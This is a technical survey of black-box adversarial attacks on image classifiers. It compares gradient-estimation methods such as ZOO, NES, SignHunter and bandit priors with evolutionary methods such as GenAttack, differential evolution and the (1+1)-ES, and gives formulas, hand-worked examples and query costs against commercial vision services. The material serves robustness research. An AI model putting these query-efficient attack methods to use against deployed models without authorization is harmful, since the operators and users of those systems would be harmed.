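# Evolutionary search and gradient estimation in black-box attacks on machine-learning models

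## Attacking a model through its answers

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, an attacker who cannot see inside the model sends it inputs and uses its answers to find an input on which it fails. Researchers run such attacks to measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when somebody tampers with its inputs. Attackers search for these inputs with two families of methods. Gradient estimation uses differences between answers to work out which small change to the input would most worsen the model's answer. Evolutionary search varies candidate inputs at random and keeps the better ones. The effort either method takes is measured in queries, where one query is one input together with the model's answer to it.

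The attack starts after the model has finished training. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, call this evasion, to distinguish it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category, and examines small changes to the picture's pixel values. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, call this the most extensively studied setting in the field.

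### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a carefully chosen change, too small to see, could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The paper called the altered inputs "adversarial examples", and these are what attackers look for. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a second image that looks identical to a human eye but that the network labels incorrectly.

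To write this down, let $x$ be the original image as a list of numbers, $y$ its correct category, $f$ the model and $\delta$ the change. A loss $L$ measures how badly the model does. The attacker then tries to solve the following problem, here in the form that Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, give it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

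The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A common loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. Another is the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong categories minus the score of the correct one. The margin is convenient because once it rises above zero, the model's top answer is wrong and the search can stop. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) minimizes the negative of the margin and also requires $x+\delta$ to remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

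*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why invisible changes to an input can change a model's answer. It uses a simple model that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. Raising every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$ increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect on the sum grows with $n$, which is large for images. Goodfellow et al. argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

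Random noise mostly lacks this effect because the effects of its individual changes cancel on average. The attacker needs the right sign for the change to each value, or at least to enough of them, and much of the difference between kinds of attack is in how the attacker finds those signs.

### Measuring the size of a change

The bound on $\delta$ requires a way to measure size, called a norm, and the literature mostly uses three. Take a patch of four grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and two ways of changing it:

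| Change to the four pixels | L-infinity (largest single change) | L2 (ordinary distance) | L0 (number of pixels changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| +4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is the same for both alterations. An L-infinity bound of 3 would allow the faint change to the whole patch but not the single brighter pixel. An L0 bound of 1 would do the opposite.

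Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, and *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for robustness tests, builds such a rescaling into its distance measures. On that scale, an L-infinity bound of 0.05, a frequent choice for photographs, lets each value change by up to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues pair it with an L2 bound of 5. Spread evenly over a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, an L2 change of 5 is about two and a half steps per value, but the attacker may instead make larger changes in a few places. Because the two bounds pose different problems, a query count under one norm does not apply to another.

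None of the three norms closely matches how people judge visual similarity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no distance metric does so perfectly, and uses all three because most earlier work used one of them.

### What each answer reveals

An attacker with full access to the model (white-box access) can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues use only the signs of the gradient, setting the perturbation to $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ in a single step. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this raised the error rate of one convolutional network to 87.15%.

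In a score-based attack, the attacker has no access to the model's gradient but uses the scores returned for each query, one number per category. These are either probabilities or the raw values behind them, called logits. A small change to the input shifts the scores slightly, so the attacker can tell whether the change helped even while the model's top answer stays correct.

In a label-only attack (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sees only the predicted category. Almost every small change to the input returns the same label, so the attacker learns something only near the boundary where the label changes. As Zheng and colleagues formulate it, a score-based attacker starts at the original image and tries to cross the boundary without exceeding the allowed bound. A label-only attacker starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards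 the original while keeping it misclassified.

Commercial services often fall somewhere between these cases. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, gave three examples from the time:

- A Clarifai service returned the probability that an image was unsafe for work.
- Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top categories, and the scores did not add up to one.
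- Google Photos attached labels with no scores at all.

They then built an attack for each level of access and ran all three against Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top category and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The success rates were 99.2%, 93.6% and 90%, respectively.

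This comparison is only a rough measure of how much seeing scores helps an attacker, since each level of access used a different algorithm and the label-only test covered 100 images where the others covered 1,000. Still, those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than two hundred times. Label-only attacks still require many queries: *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says that they often need up to tens of thousands, most of them nearly identical to one another.

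Attackers can avoid some or all of these queries by crafting the image on a surrogate model they own and hoping the image also fools the target.

### Goals, budgets and how to count

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder. Meunier and colleagues ran the same evolution strategy against Inception-v3 for both goals, under the same bound. It needed an average of 630 queries for untargeted attacks and 6,662 for targeted ones. They had given the harder targeted attacks a larger budget, 100,000 queries instead of 10,000.

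A query budget is the number of queries after which an attack counts as a failure. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes it in the definition of the attacker's task, which is to find an adversarial example within the perturbation bound using no more than $n$ queries. The limit can represent time or money. Ilyas and colleagues noted that Clarifai charged upwards of \$2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack on a single image would cost about \$2,400. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 queries per image as standard in the literature.

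The usual query budget is too small to estimate even one gradient by measuring the slope for each input value separately. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, or 268,203 in all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *ZOO* that this method takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries for one gradient, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients. The usual budget would cover less than 2% of the queries for the first.

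A label-only attacker gets even less information. One label out of ImageNet's 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits, so 10,000 answers carry at most about 100,000 bits, fewer than there are signs to find. A label-only attack therefore can't work out the right sign for every value from that many answers. It can still succeed because many different changes will fool the model, and it needs to find only one.

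The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack succeeds within its budget. Researchers normally leave out images that the model already got wrong. A high success rate shows that a model is fragile, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is robust, because an attack can fail even on a fragile model. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) observes that known black-box attacks come with no guarantee of success.

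Alongside the success rate, papers report the mean and median number of queries, which can differ greatly. One of Meunier and colleagues' attacks had a mean of 424 queries and a median of 20. Half of its successes took 20 queries or fewer, but a minority of images that needed far more raised the mean.

A mean query count is also of little use without the success rate, because query statistics commonly cover only successful attacks. A method that fails on the hard images therefore appears to need few queries. In one of Andriushchenko and colleagues' L2 tests, their own method averaged 1,100 queries and failed on 7.1% of images, while SimBA averaged 651 and failed on 35.5%. But on the images that every method in the test attacked successfully, their method averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647.

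### Two families of search

Gradient estimation approximates the gradient that a black-box model hides. The attacker queries the model on two inputs that differ slightly along some direction, and the difference between the answers gives the slope of the loss along that direction. By combining enough of these differences, the attacker gets an approximate gradient and can use it in place of the true one in methods designed for full access, which work very well. However, estimating the gradient takes many queries before the attacker can update the image. The attack also depends on the gradient being useful, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that some defended models have gradients that mislead this kind of attack.

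Evolutionary search doesn't need a gradient. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, which is to keep a population of candidates, give each a score called its fitness, select the better ones, and mutate or recombine them to produce new candidates. The method only needs a way to tell better candidates from worse, so it also applies where a gradient may not exist, such as when the candidates are sentences. Its weakness is that it may use only the ranking of the candidates and ignore how much better one scored than another.

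Some attacks are hard to classify as either evolutionary search or gradient estimation. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the best-known attack named after an evolutionary method, uses random samples to estimate a gradient, so it belongs with gradient estimation. Random search proposes one change at a time and keeps it if the loss improves, which makes it almost the same as an evolution strategy with one parent and one child. Recent papers such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) present gradient estimation and random search as the two main ways of using scores. A win for random search counts as a win for evolutionary search only if random search is classified as an evolutionary method.

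Opinion was already divided in 2019 on when evolutionary search needs fewer queries than gradient estimation or succeeds more often. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) stated that general-purpose search heuristics, applied directly, could not compete with gradient-based attacks on query count, but that several newer gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones by a wide margin. Both statements can be true if the details of a search method matter more than the family it belongs to.

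Several kinds of evidence help with different parts of the question. Proofs can show how the number of queries grows with the number of input values, but only under assumptions that practical attacks tend to break. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved convergence for one variant of their attack, which averaged 153 queries in their tests, but the variant they recommend averaged 73 and falls outside the proof. A first demonstration shows that a method can work on some model, often without comparing it to a serious rival. Controlled comparisons test methods on the same images with the same perturbation bound and query budget. They give the most direct evidence of which method needs fewer queries, although the people running them have usually just invented one of the methods. Benchmarks run many methods through the same code, as Zheng and colleagues did with 29 query-based attacks. This removes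 many differences in implementation, but a ranking does not by itself explain why a method came first.

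## How gradient estimation works

All gradient-estimation attacks compare the model's outputs for slightly different inputs. They differ in which inputs they choose and how they use the outputs to change the image. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2017 and 2019.

### One input value at a time

The ZOO attack of Chen and colleagues measures the slope separately for each value in the image. Write $L(x)$ for the loss on image $x$, leaving out the model and the label. To find how the loss depends on value number $i$, the attacker raises that value by a small amount $h$, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two answers:

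$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position $i$. Chen and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001. For a 299-by-299 photograph, estimating the full gradient for a single step takes 536,406 queries.

ZOO needs fewer queries per step because it changes the image after estimating only part of the gradient. It picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, changes those values, and picks another 128. It also picks more often from regions where it has already made large changes, because pixels near the main object usually matter more than pixels in the corners.

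Chen and colleagues tried this on 150 ImageNet photographs, allowing up to 1,500 rounds per photograph and confining changes to a coarse 32-by-32 grid. They fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of the photographs. In 1,500 rounds the attack estimates 192,000 slopes, fewer than the full gradient of one original image contains, so the attacker doesn't need the whole gradient. But 1,500 rounds require 384,000 queries, far above the usual budget of 10,000.

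The attack also depends on a loss that responds measurably to tiny changes. A well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one category, which leaves the others close to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore take logarithms of the probabilities. An increase from one in a million to two in a million barely changes a rival category's probability, but it raises the natural logarithm by 0.69.

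### Random directions

A ZOO query provides information about only one value. The attacker can instead change every value at once, each by a random amount, and measure the slope along that combined direction. The theory behind this uses a smoothed version of the loss:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\big]$$

This is the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies of the image. Each copy adds a random direction $u$, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, multiplied by the smoothing width $\sigma$. The smoothed loss has a convenient gradient:

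$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\, u\big]$$

The right-hand side contains loss values and random directions but no derivative of the model. Moving $x$ moves the whole cloud, and the attacker knows the formula for the cloud, so the attacker can differentiate that formula instead of the hidden network.

An average over a few samples approximates this expectation badly, because each term contains the full height of the loss, most of which has nothing to do with the slope. Mirrored pairs remove that height. For every direction $u$ the attacker also queries $-u$ and takes the difference:

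$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The estimate takes $2n$ queries for $n$ directions, whatever the size of the image. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) shows that it amounts to finite differences along random directions. Each term is approximately $(\nabla L \cdot u_i)\,u_i$, the slope along a direction multiplied by the direction itself, so steeper directions count for more. If the loss falls along $u_i$, the negative slope reverses the direction, so for a small enough $\sigma$ every pair's term points uphill or is zero. This is why a few dozen directions can improve an image with 268,203 values, although they are far too few to recover its gradient.

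### One estimate by hand

Take a loss with three variables, $L(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3^2$, at the point $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, where it equals 0.75. The true gradient there is $(3, -2, 1)$, which the attacker doesn't know. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and two directions (round numbers in place of real random draws), the four queries return:

| Direction $u$ | $L(x+\sigma u)$ | $L(x-\sigma u)$ | Slope along $u$ |
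|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, −1) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 1 |
| (0.5, −1, 0.5) | 1.1525 | 0.3525 | 4 |

Each slope is the difference between the two answers divided by $2\sigma = 0.2$. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives $(1, 0.5, -1)$ and $(2, -4, 2)$, and their average is the estimate:

$$\hat g = (1.5,\ -1.75,\ 0.5)$$

The estimate gets all three signs right, though the sizes are wrong. Moving each variable by 0.01 in the direction of its estimated sign raises the loss from 0.75 to about 0.81. With the first pair alone, the attacker would have got two of the three signs wrong, and the same kind of step would have raised the loss by almost nothing. The second direction happened to lie much closer to the true gradient, and its slope of 4 gave it most of the weight in the estimate.

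Measuring each variable separately would have taken six queries, so the saving here is small. It becomes large when the image has hundreds of thousands of values and the attacker still uses a few dozen queries.

### The NES attack, step by step

Ilyas and colleagues put this estimator inside projected gradient descent, a standard attack for people with full access to the model. Their main experiments were targeted, so the probability of the target category takes the place of $L$. One round goes as follows:

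1. Draw random directions from a Gaussian, with one number for every value in the image.
2. Query the image shifted by $\sigma = 0.001$ along each direction and along its mirror image.
3. Combine the answers into $\hat g$ with the formula for mirrored pairs.
4. Move every value of the image by a step $\eta = 0.01$, up or down according to the sign of $\hat g$.
5. Pull any value that has moved more than $\epsilon = 0.05$ from the original back to that bound.

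The last two steps fit in one line, where $\Pi$ stands for the pulling back:

$$x^{(t)} = \Pi_{[x-\epsilon,\ x+\epsilon]}\big(x^{(t-1)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_t)\big)$$

The attacker repeats the round until the model returns the target label or the allowed queries run out. For models that return only labels, Ilyas and colleagues build a substitute score from how noise added to the input affects the target label's rank.

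"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" sets the population size to 50. In the text, this means 50 queries per step, for 25 directions and their mirror images, but in the pseudocode it means 50 pairs, or 100 queries. At 50 queries per step, the median successful attack of 11,550 queries took 231 steps. A value can move from the original to the edge of the bound in five steps, so most of the steps must have cancelled one another or pushed values against the bound. Any single estimate is poor, but the attack makes progress because correct signs outnumber wrong ones over many steps.

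The NES attack takes its name from natural evolution strategies, which search by moving a distribution of candidates towards better values. The attack keeps the width of this distribution fixed, and Ilyas and colleagues describe it as closer to traditional gradient-based methods than to evolutionary algorithms.

### Estimating only the signs

The NES attack estimates the size of each slope but uses only its sign. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how many signs an attacker needs to get right. They gave a random 20% of the values the correct sign and set the rest by coin toss. About half of the coin tosses were also correct, so about 60% of all the signs were right. A single step with $\epsilon = 0.05$ still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attacker can therefore succeed often with signs that are only somewhat more accurate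 than chance.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, built SignHunter, an attack that looks for the signs of the gradient directly. It starts with a random list of signs and applies them to the image. Then it flips all the signs and keeps the flip only if the loss rises. It does the same with the first half of the list, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single signs.

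Suppose the true gradient is $(3, 3, -2, -2)$ and the search starts from $(+,+,+,+)$. The slope in that direction is $3 + 3 - 2 - 2 = 2$. Flipping all four signs gives −2, so the attacker undoes it. Flipping the first half gives −10, so the attacker undoes that too. Flipping the second half gives 10, and all four signs are correct after three flips. With four values, this saves only one flip compared with testing each sign separately. But an image with 268,202 values would also take three flips if the first half of the signs were already right and the second half wrong.

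In a real gradient, some signs within a block should flip and others shouldn't, and the change in loss shows only which group carries more weight. On a 299-by-299 image, 10,000 queries let the attack finish the round with 4,096 blocks, each about 65 values long, and start the next, but it never reaches single values. It works to the extent that a majority decision for each block gets enough signs right.

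Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call SignHunter's method sign-based gradient estimation, but its procedure is also very close to random search, since it proposes a change and keeps it if the loss improves. The main difference is that SignHunter follows a fixed order of blocks, while random search draws its changes at random. SignHunter only needs a comparison of which of two losses is higher, and it never divides their difference by a distance to compute a slope. So if SignHunter beats the NES attack, that isn't clear evidence that computing slopes works better than ranking candidates.

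### Reusing earlier estimates

The NES attack estimates each gradient without prior information about it. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues prove that its estimator is close to the best possible for an attacker with no such information. Any large reduction in queries therefore has to come from prior knowledge, and they found two sources of it.

One way to reduce the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient is to reuse information from the previous step. "Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors" tracked the true gradient at every step of the NES attack on 1,000 photographs. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so the old gradient's direction accounts for about 81% of the new gradient's squared length. The paper's own attack uses a method from bandit problems,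 which involve choosing repeatedly while learning from the results. It carries a running estimate of the gradient from one step to the next and corrects it with new queries. Because an attacker has only an estimate of the old gradient, reusing it helps less than the 81% suggests. But errors that are independent from step to step tend to average out in the running estimate, while the part that the gradients share builds up.

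The image itself is the other source of information about the gradient. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and Ilyas and colleagues found that neighbouring entries of the gradient also tend to be similar. They averaged the gradient over square blocks and measured how well the result aligned with the original. Tiling uses the similarity between neighbouring entries by giving every pixel in a block the same change. In their L-infinity test, carrying the gradient estimate forward from step to step cut the failure rate from 22.2% to 11.6%, and adding tiling cut it to 4.6%.

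### Searching a smaller space

Tiling reduces the number of values the attacker has to find. With blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, a 299 by 299 image has 23 by 23 blocks, which gives 1,587 values over three colours instead of 268,203. The model still receives a full-size image, and only the change made to it is blocky.

Chen and colleagues had already used a similar technique in ZOO. They searched for a small image of changes, 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the photograph, which left 3,072 values to search. The risk is that none of the changes the small image can express will fool the model. For a photograph of a bagel, they found no adversarial example on the 32-by-32 grid, even when any wrong answer counted as a success.

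A harder attack on the same photograph aimed to make Inception-v3 classify it as a grand piano. The attack started on the coarse grid, moved to 64 by 64 and later 128 by 128 pixels, and succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. Without this gradual enlargement, it did not succeed within its limit of 20,000 rounds, because a large space was too slow to search from the start. The coarse grid allows quick early progress, and the finer grids supply the detail needed to finish. The test used only one photograph, chosen for its difficulty, so it shows that the order of grid sizes can matter but not how often it does.

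AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO, combines a smaller search space with random directions. It shrinks the space either by plain resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization and Its Application to Adversarial Machine Learning*, Liu and Chen report that AutoZOOM needed about 83% fewer queries than ZOO to get a similar-looking result on a photograph of a bagel. They credit the random directions, but the two attacks also reduce the search space somewhat differently, and a comparison on one photograph can't show how much each difference contributed.

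An evolutionary attack can also use tiling, which applies the same change to a whole block, and it benefits from having fewer values to search. If only one of the attacks in a comparison uses tiling, the result is weak evidence about how gradient estimation compares with evolutionary search.

### Choosing the width and the number of samples

An attacker who uses random directions has to set the smoothing width and the number of directions. With a large width, the attacker estimates the slope of a smoothed loss, which may differ from the slope at the image itself. The difference shows up in the three-variable example if the attacker saves queries by comparing each noisy copy with the original point instead of with its mirror image. Along $(1, 0.5, -1)$ the true slope is 1, but the one-sided estimate is 1.1 with a width of 0.1 and 2 with a width of 1, because the loss curves upwards in the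 third variable. In a mirrored pair, the curvature raises the loss equally at both points, so it cancels in the difference. It cancels completely here because the curve is a parabola, while other curves leave a smaller error.

The one-sided version needs fewer queries because all the directions share one query at the original point. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) use it in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* and find 20 directions sufficient in their experiments. Each estimate then takes 21 queries, compared with 40 for mirrored pairs. This is a real saving only if the width is small enough to keep the curvature error low.

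If the width is too small, the two answers become almost equal and rounding error hides the difference. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which many pixels are pure black or white. They had used a formula to keep each pixel between 0 and 1, but near those limits it shrank their changes so much that the estimated slopes vanished. For MNIST, they dropped the formula and clipped values outside the range to 0 or 1.

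The usual widths also depend on the model accepting fractional brightness values. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If a service rounds its inputs to those levels, rounding removes a ZOO change of 0.0001 to an unaltered photograph, and Gaussian noise with a width of 0.001 would alter only about 5% of the values. An attacker who tuned the width on a local copy of a model might find that the service's outputs barely change and wrongly conclude that the service is robust.

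The number of directions trades accuracy against progress. With a budget of 10,000 queries, an attacker who spends 50 on each estimate can take 200 steps, but one who spends 1,000 can take only ten. Liu and Chen point out that extra directions reduce the random scatter of the estimate and leave the error from smoothing untouched. This helps to diagnose an attack that stalls:

- If both queries in most pairs return the same score, the width is probably too small.
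- If the loss wanders up and down, the attacker probably needs more directions per step.
- If the loss climbs steadily but the budget runs out first, fewer directions would probably do better.
- If extra directions don't help at all, the width may be too large.

These signs aren't conclusive, since a defence that tampers with the scores can produce some of the same symptoms.

### Learning the gradient

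ZOO and the NES attack draw fresh samples at every step. Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGrad*, change the estimator itself by training a small neural network to output the gradient. The training uses pairs of nearby inputs whose losses are known. For two inputs separated by a small shift $\tau$, the network's output $g$ should satisfy

$$L(x + \tau) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \tau$$

and training reduces the mismatch over many pairs. This much comes from a method of 2020, explicit gradient learning. Kfir and colleagues add weights from CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which directions are worth searching, so that pairs in promising regions count for more. Their full version, EvoGrad2, also includes a term for curvature. They prove that this term makes the error shrink with the square of the sampling radius, where the older method's error shrinks only in proportion to it.

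EvoGrad2 solved 94.9% of a standard collection of artificial test functions with up to 640 variables, compared with 82.1% for explicit gradient learning and 61.2% for CMA-ES alone. But the network needs data before it becomes useful, and EvoGrad2 pulled ahead only at around 8,000 evaluations. An attacker with the usual 10,000 queries would have used most of them by then.

Kfir and colleagues also attacked image classifiers. The learned gradients led to much smaller changes than CMA-ES, with a mean squared error of 0.001 against 0.05, but took six to seven hours, compared with 20 minutes for CMA-ES. Starting EvoGrad from the result of a CMA-ES run cut the time to three hours. Kfir and colleagues report hours but not queries, so the test can't show whether the new estimator would save an attacker any queries.

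## How genetic algorithms and evolution strategies work

In evolutionary search, every query tests a candidate that could itself be the adversarial example, and the model's output determines how much that candidate influences the next ones. An attacker who estimates a gradient instead uses most queries to test points very close to the current image, only to measure a slope.

### The common loop

In the general loop that Dong and colleagues describe, the attacker repeats four steps:

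1. Evaluate: query the model on each new candidate and turn the answer into a fitness.
2. Select: choose parents, usually favouring the fitter ones.
3. Vary: make children by mixing parents, changing them at random, or both.
4. Replace: decide which parents and children form the next generation.

Only the first step costs queries. The other three run on the attacker's own computer, and they are where the algorithms differ.

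An evolution strategy follows the same loop as a genetic algorithm, but it carries a probability distribution from one round to the next instead of a set of good candidates. Hansen's *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) describes a search that draws candidates from the distribution, evaluates them, and uses the results to adjust the distribution. The search can then discard all the candidates, because the distribution's centre and spread hold the information gained from them.

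### GenAttack

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, designed a genetic algorithm for targeted, score-based attacks under an L-infinity bound. Each candidate is a complete altered image, and the first generation consists of copies of the original with uniform random noise of up to $\epsilon$ on every value. The fitness of a candidate $x$ for the target category $t$ is

$$F(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f(x)_c$$

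This is the logarithm of the odds the model gives the target. It is zero when the target's probability is 50% and negative below that. The target's probability alone would also have worked as the fitness, but Alzantot and colleagues found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other categories' probabilities as well.

The fittest candidate, called the elite, passes unchanged into the next generation. To fill each remaining place, the attacker draws two parents at random. Candidate $i$ has the following chance in each draw, where a lower temperature $\tau$ favours the fittest candidates more strongly:

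$$P_i = \frac{e^{F_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{F_j/\tau}}$$

Crossover then builds a child by taking each value from one parent or the other at random. Mutation adds noise, drawn uniformly between $-\alpha\epsilon$ and $+\alpha\epsilon$, to each of the child's values with probability $\rho$. The attacker then clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. The attack ends when the model assigns the elite to the target category.

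### One generation by hand

Take an image of four grey pixels, each of which may change by at most 4 brightness steps. Suppose there are only two categories and the log odds of the target are $-3 + 0.4\delta_1 - 0.2\delta_2 + 0.2\delta_3 - 0.2\delta_4$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. The attacker doesn't know this formula and sees only the probabilities. With a temperature of 1, four random candidates might look like this:

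| Candidate | Changes to the four pixels | Target probability | Fitness | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −2, +1, +1 | 20% | −1.4 | 45% |
| B | +1, +2, +3, −3 | 14% | −1.8 | 30% |
| C | −1, −4, +2, 0 | 10% | −2.2 | 20% |
| D | −2, +1, −1, −2 | 2% | −3.8 | 4% |

A is the elite and survives. Suppose that the draws pair A with B, A with C, and B with C, and that mutation changes only the fourth pixel of the second child, raising it by 4. That would take it to +5, so the attacker clips it to +4.

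| Parents | After crossover | After mutation and clipping | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +3, −2, +3, −3 | +3, −2, +3, −3 | 45% |
| A and C | +3, −4, +1, +1 | +3, −4, +1, +4 | 17% |
| B and C | +1, −4, +2, −3 | +1, −4, +2, −3 | 31% |

The best target probability has risen from 20% to 45%. The child of A and B beats both parents because it combines A's strong first two pixels with B's strong last two. The mutation lowered the second child's probability, which would otherwise have been 27%.

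Crossover works so well here because each pixel contributes to the log odds independently of the others. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so combining halves of two good candidates may produce one that is worse than either.

The first generation used four queries, and the second needs only three new ones because the elite has already been queried. The published GenAttack algorithm queries the elite again in every generation, although a deterministic model will return the same output.

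The crossover rule, as printed, favours the worse parent. Alzantot and colleagues set the chance of taking a value from the first parent to $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$. If A and D were the parents, A would supply 27% of the child's values and D, by far the worst candidate, would supply 73%. The same thing happens at every crossover between unequal parents. Fitness is positive only when the target probability is above 50%, and by then the attack has already succeeded. The rule is therefore only ever applied to fitnesses that are negative or zero, and the parent with the lower fitness gets the larger share.

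This is probably an error in the write-up. The surrounding text refers to selection probabilities, and if the chances from the table were used instead of the fitnesses, A would supply 92% of the values. Anyone who reimplements GenAttack for a comparison has to pick one version, and the choice may well affect the query count.

### Making a genetic algorithm affordable

A large population explores more in each generation, but every member requires a query. Alzantot and colleagues tried several sizes on 20 images and settled on a population of six, which balanced the number of generations against the number of queries. Six is very small for a genetic algorithm and allows little variety, so the search relies heavily on mutation.

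For ImageNet photographs they made two further changes. The first is a smaller search space, a coarse grid of changes like the one in ZOO. The second is a mutation rate and range that shrink when progress stops:

$$\rho = \max(0.1,\ 0.5 \times 0.9^{k}), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\ 0.4 \times 0.9^{k})$$

The counter $k$ increases by one each time the elite goes 100 generations without improving. Early on, about half the values mutate in each child. This helps the search explore widely, but later the same mutation rate would destroy good candidates faster than it improved them.

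The mutation rate decays slowly. With six candidates, 100 generations without progress take 600 queries. If each increase of $k$ requires another 100 such generations, the rate reaches its floor after 16 increases, or 9,600 queries. Alzantot and colleagues allowed a million queries per photograph. Under the more usual limit of 10,000, the later part of this schedule would have little effect.

GenAttack enforces the perturbation bound by clipping, whereas *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) includes the size of the perturbation in the fitness function, which rewards candidates for both fooling the model and staying close to the original. *POBA-GA* also starts from several kinds of noise, with different strengths and numbers of altered points, to give crossover more variety. Its search can continue shrinking the perturbation after fooling the model, so its query count measures a different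 task from that of GenAttack, which stops at the first success.

### Differential evolution

Differential evolution also keeps a population, but it takes its random changes from the population itself. To build a child, the attacker picks three different candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ and computes

$$v = a + F\,(b - c)$$

where $F$ is a fixed number, often 0.5 (and unrelated to the fitness above). The child then competes with one existing candidate and takes its place if it scores at least as well.

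Differential evolution suits attacks that alter only a few pixels, because a candidate can hold a pixel's position along with its new value. Suppose each candidate lists a row, a column and a brightness. From $a = (100, 40, 200)$, $b = (120, 60, 90)$ and $c = (80, 50, 130)$, the child $a + 0.5(b - c)$ is $(120, 45, 180)$. Both the position and the brightness change, and the attacker doesn't need to set a separate step size for each.

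The differences also shrink on their own. While the candidates are scattered across the image, $b - c$ is usually large and the children land far away. Once the population gathers in one promising region, the differences are small and the search becomes local. If the population gathers too early around a poor solution, the differences become too small for the search to escape it.

Many versions of differential evolution add a crossover step, in which the child takes some of its entries from the candidate it will compete with. Dong and colleagues classify the One Pixel Attack, which searches for the positions and colours of a few pixels to alter, as a version without crossover.

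### One parent, one child

The simplest evolution strategy keeps a single candidate $m$ and a step size $\sigma$. In each round of the (1+1)-ES, the attacker draws one child, $m' = m + \sigma X$, where $X$ is a list of random numbers. In the version that Meunier and colleagues print, the search minimizes a function, which for an attack could be the negative of the margin:

- If the child is at least as good as the parent, it becomes the new parent and $\sigma$ doubles.
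- Otherwise the parent stays and $\sigma$ is multiplied by $2^{-1/4}$, or about 0.84.

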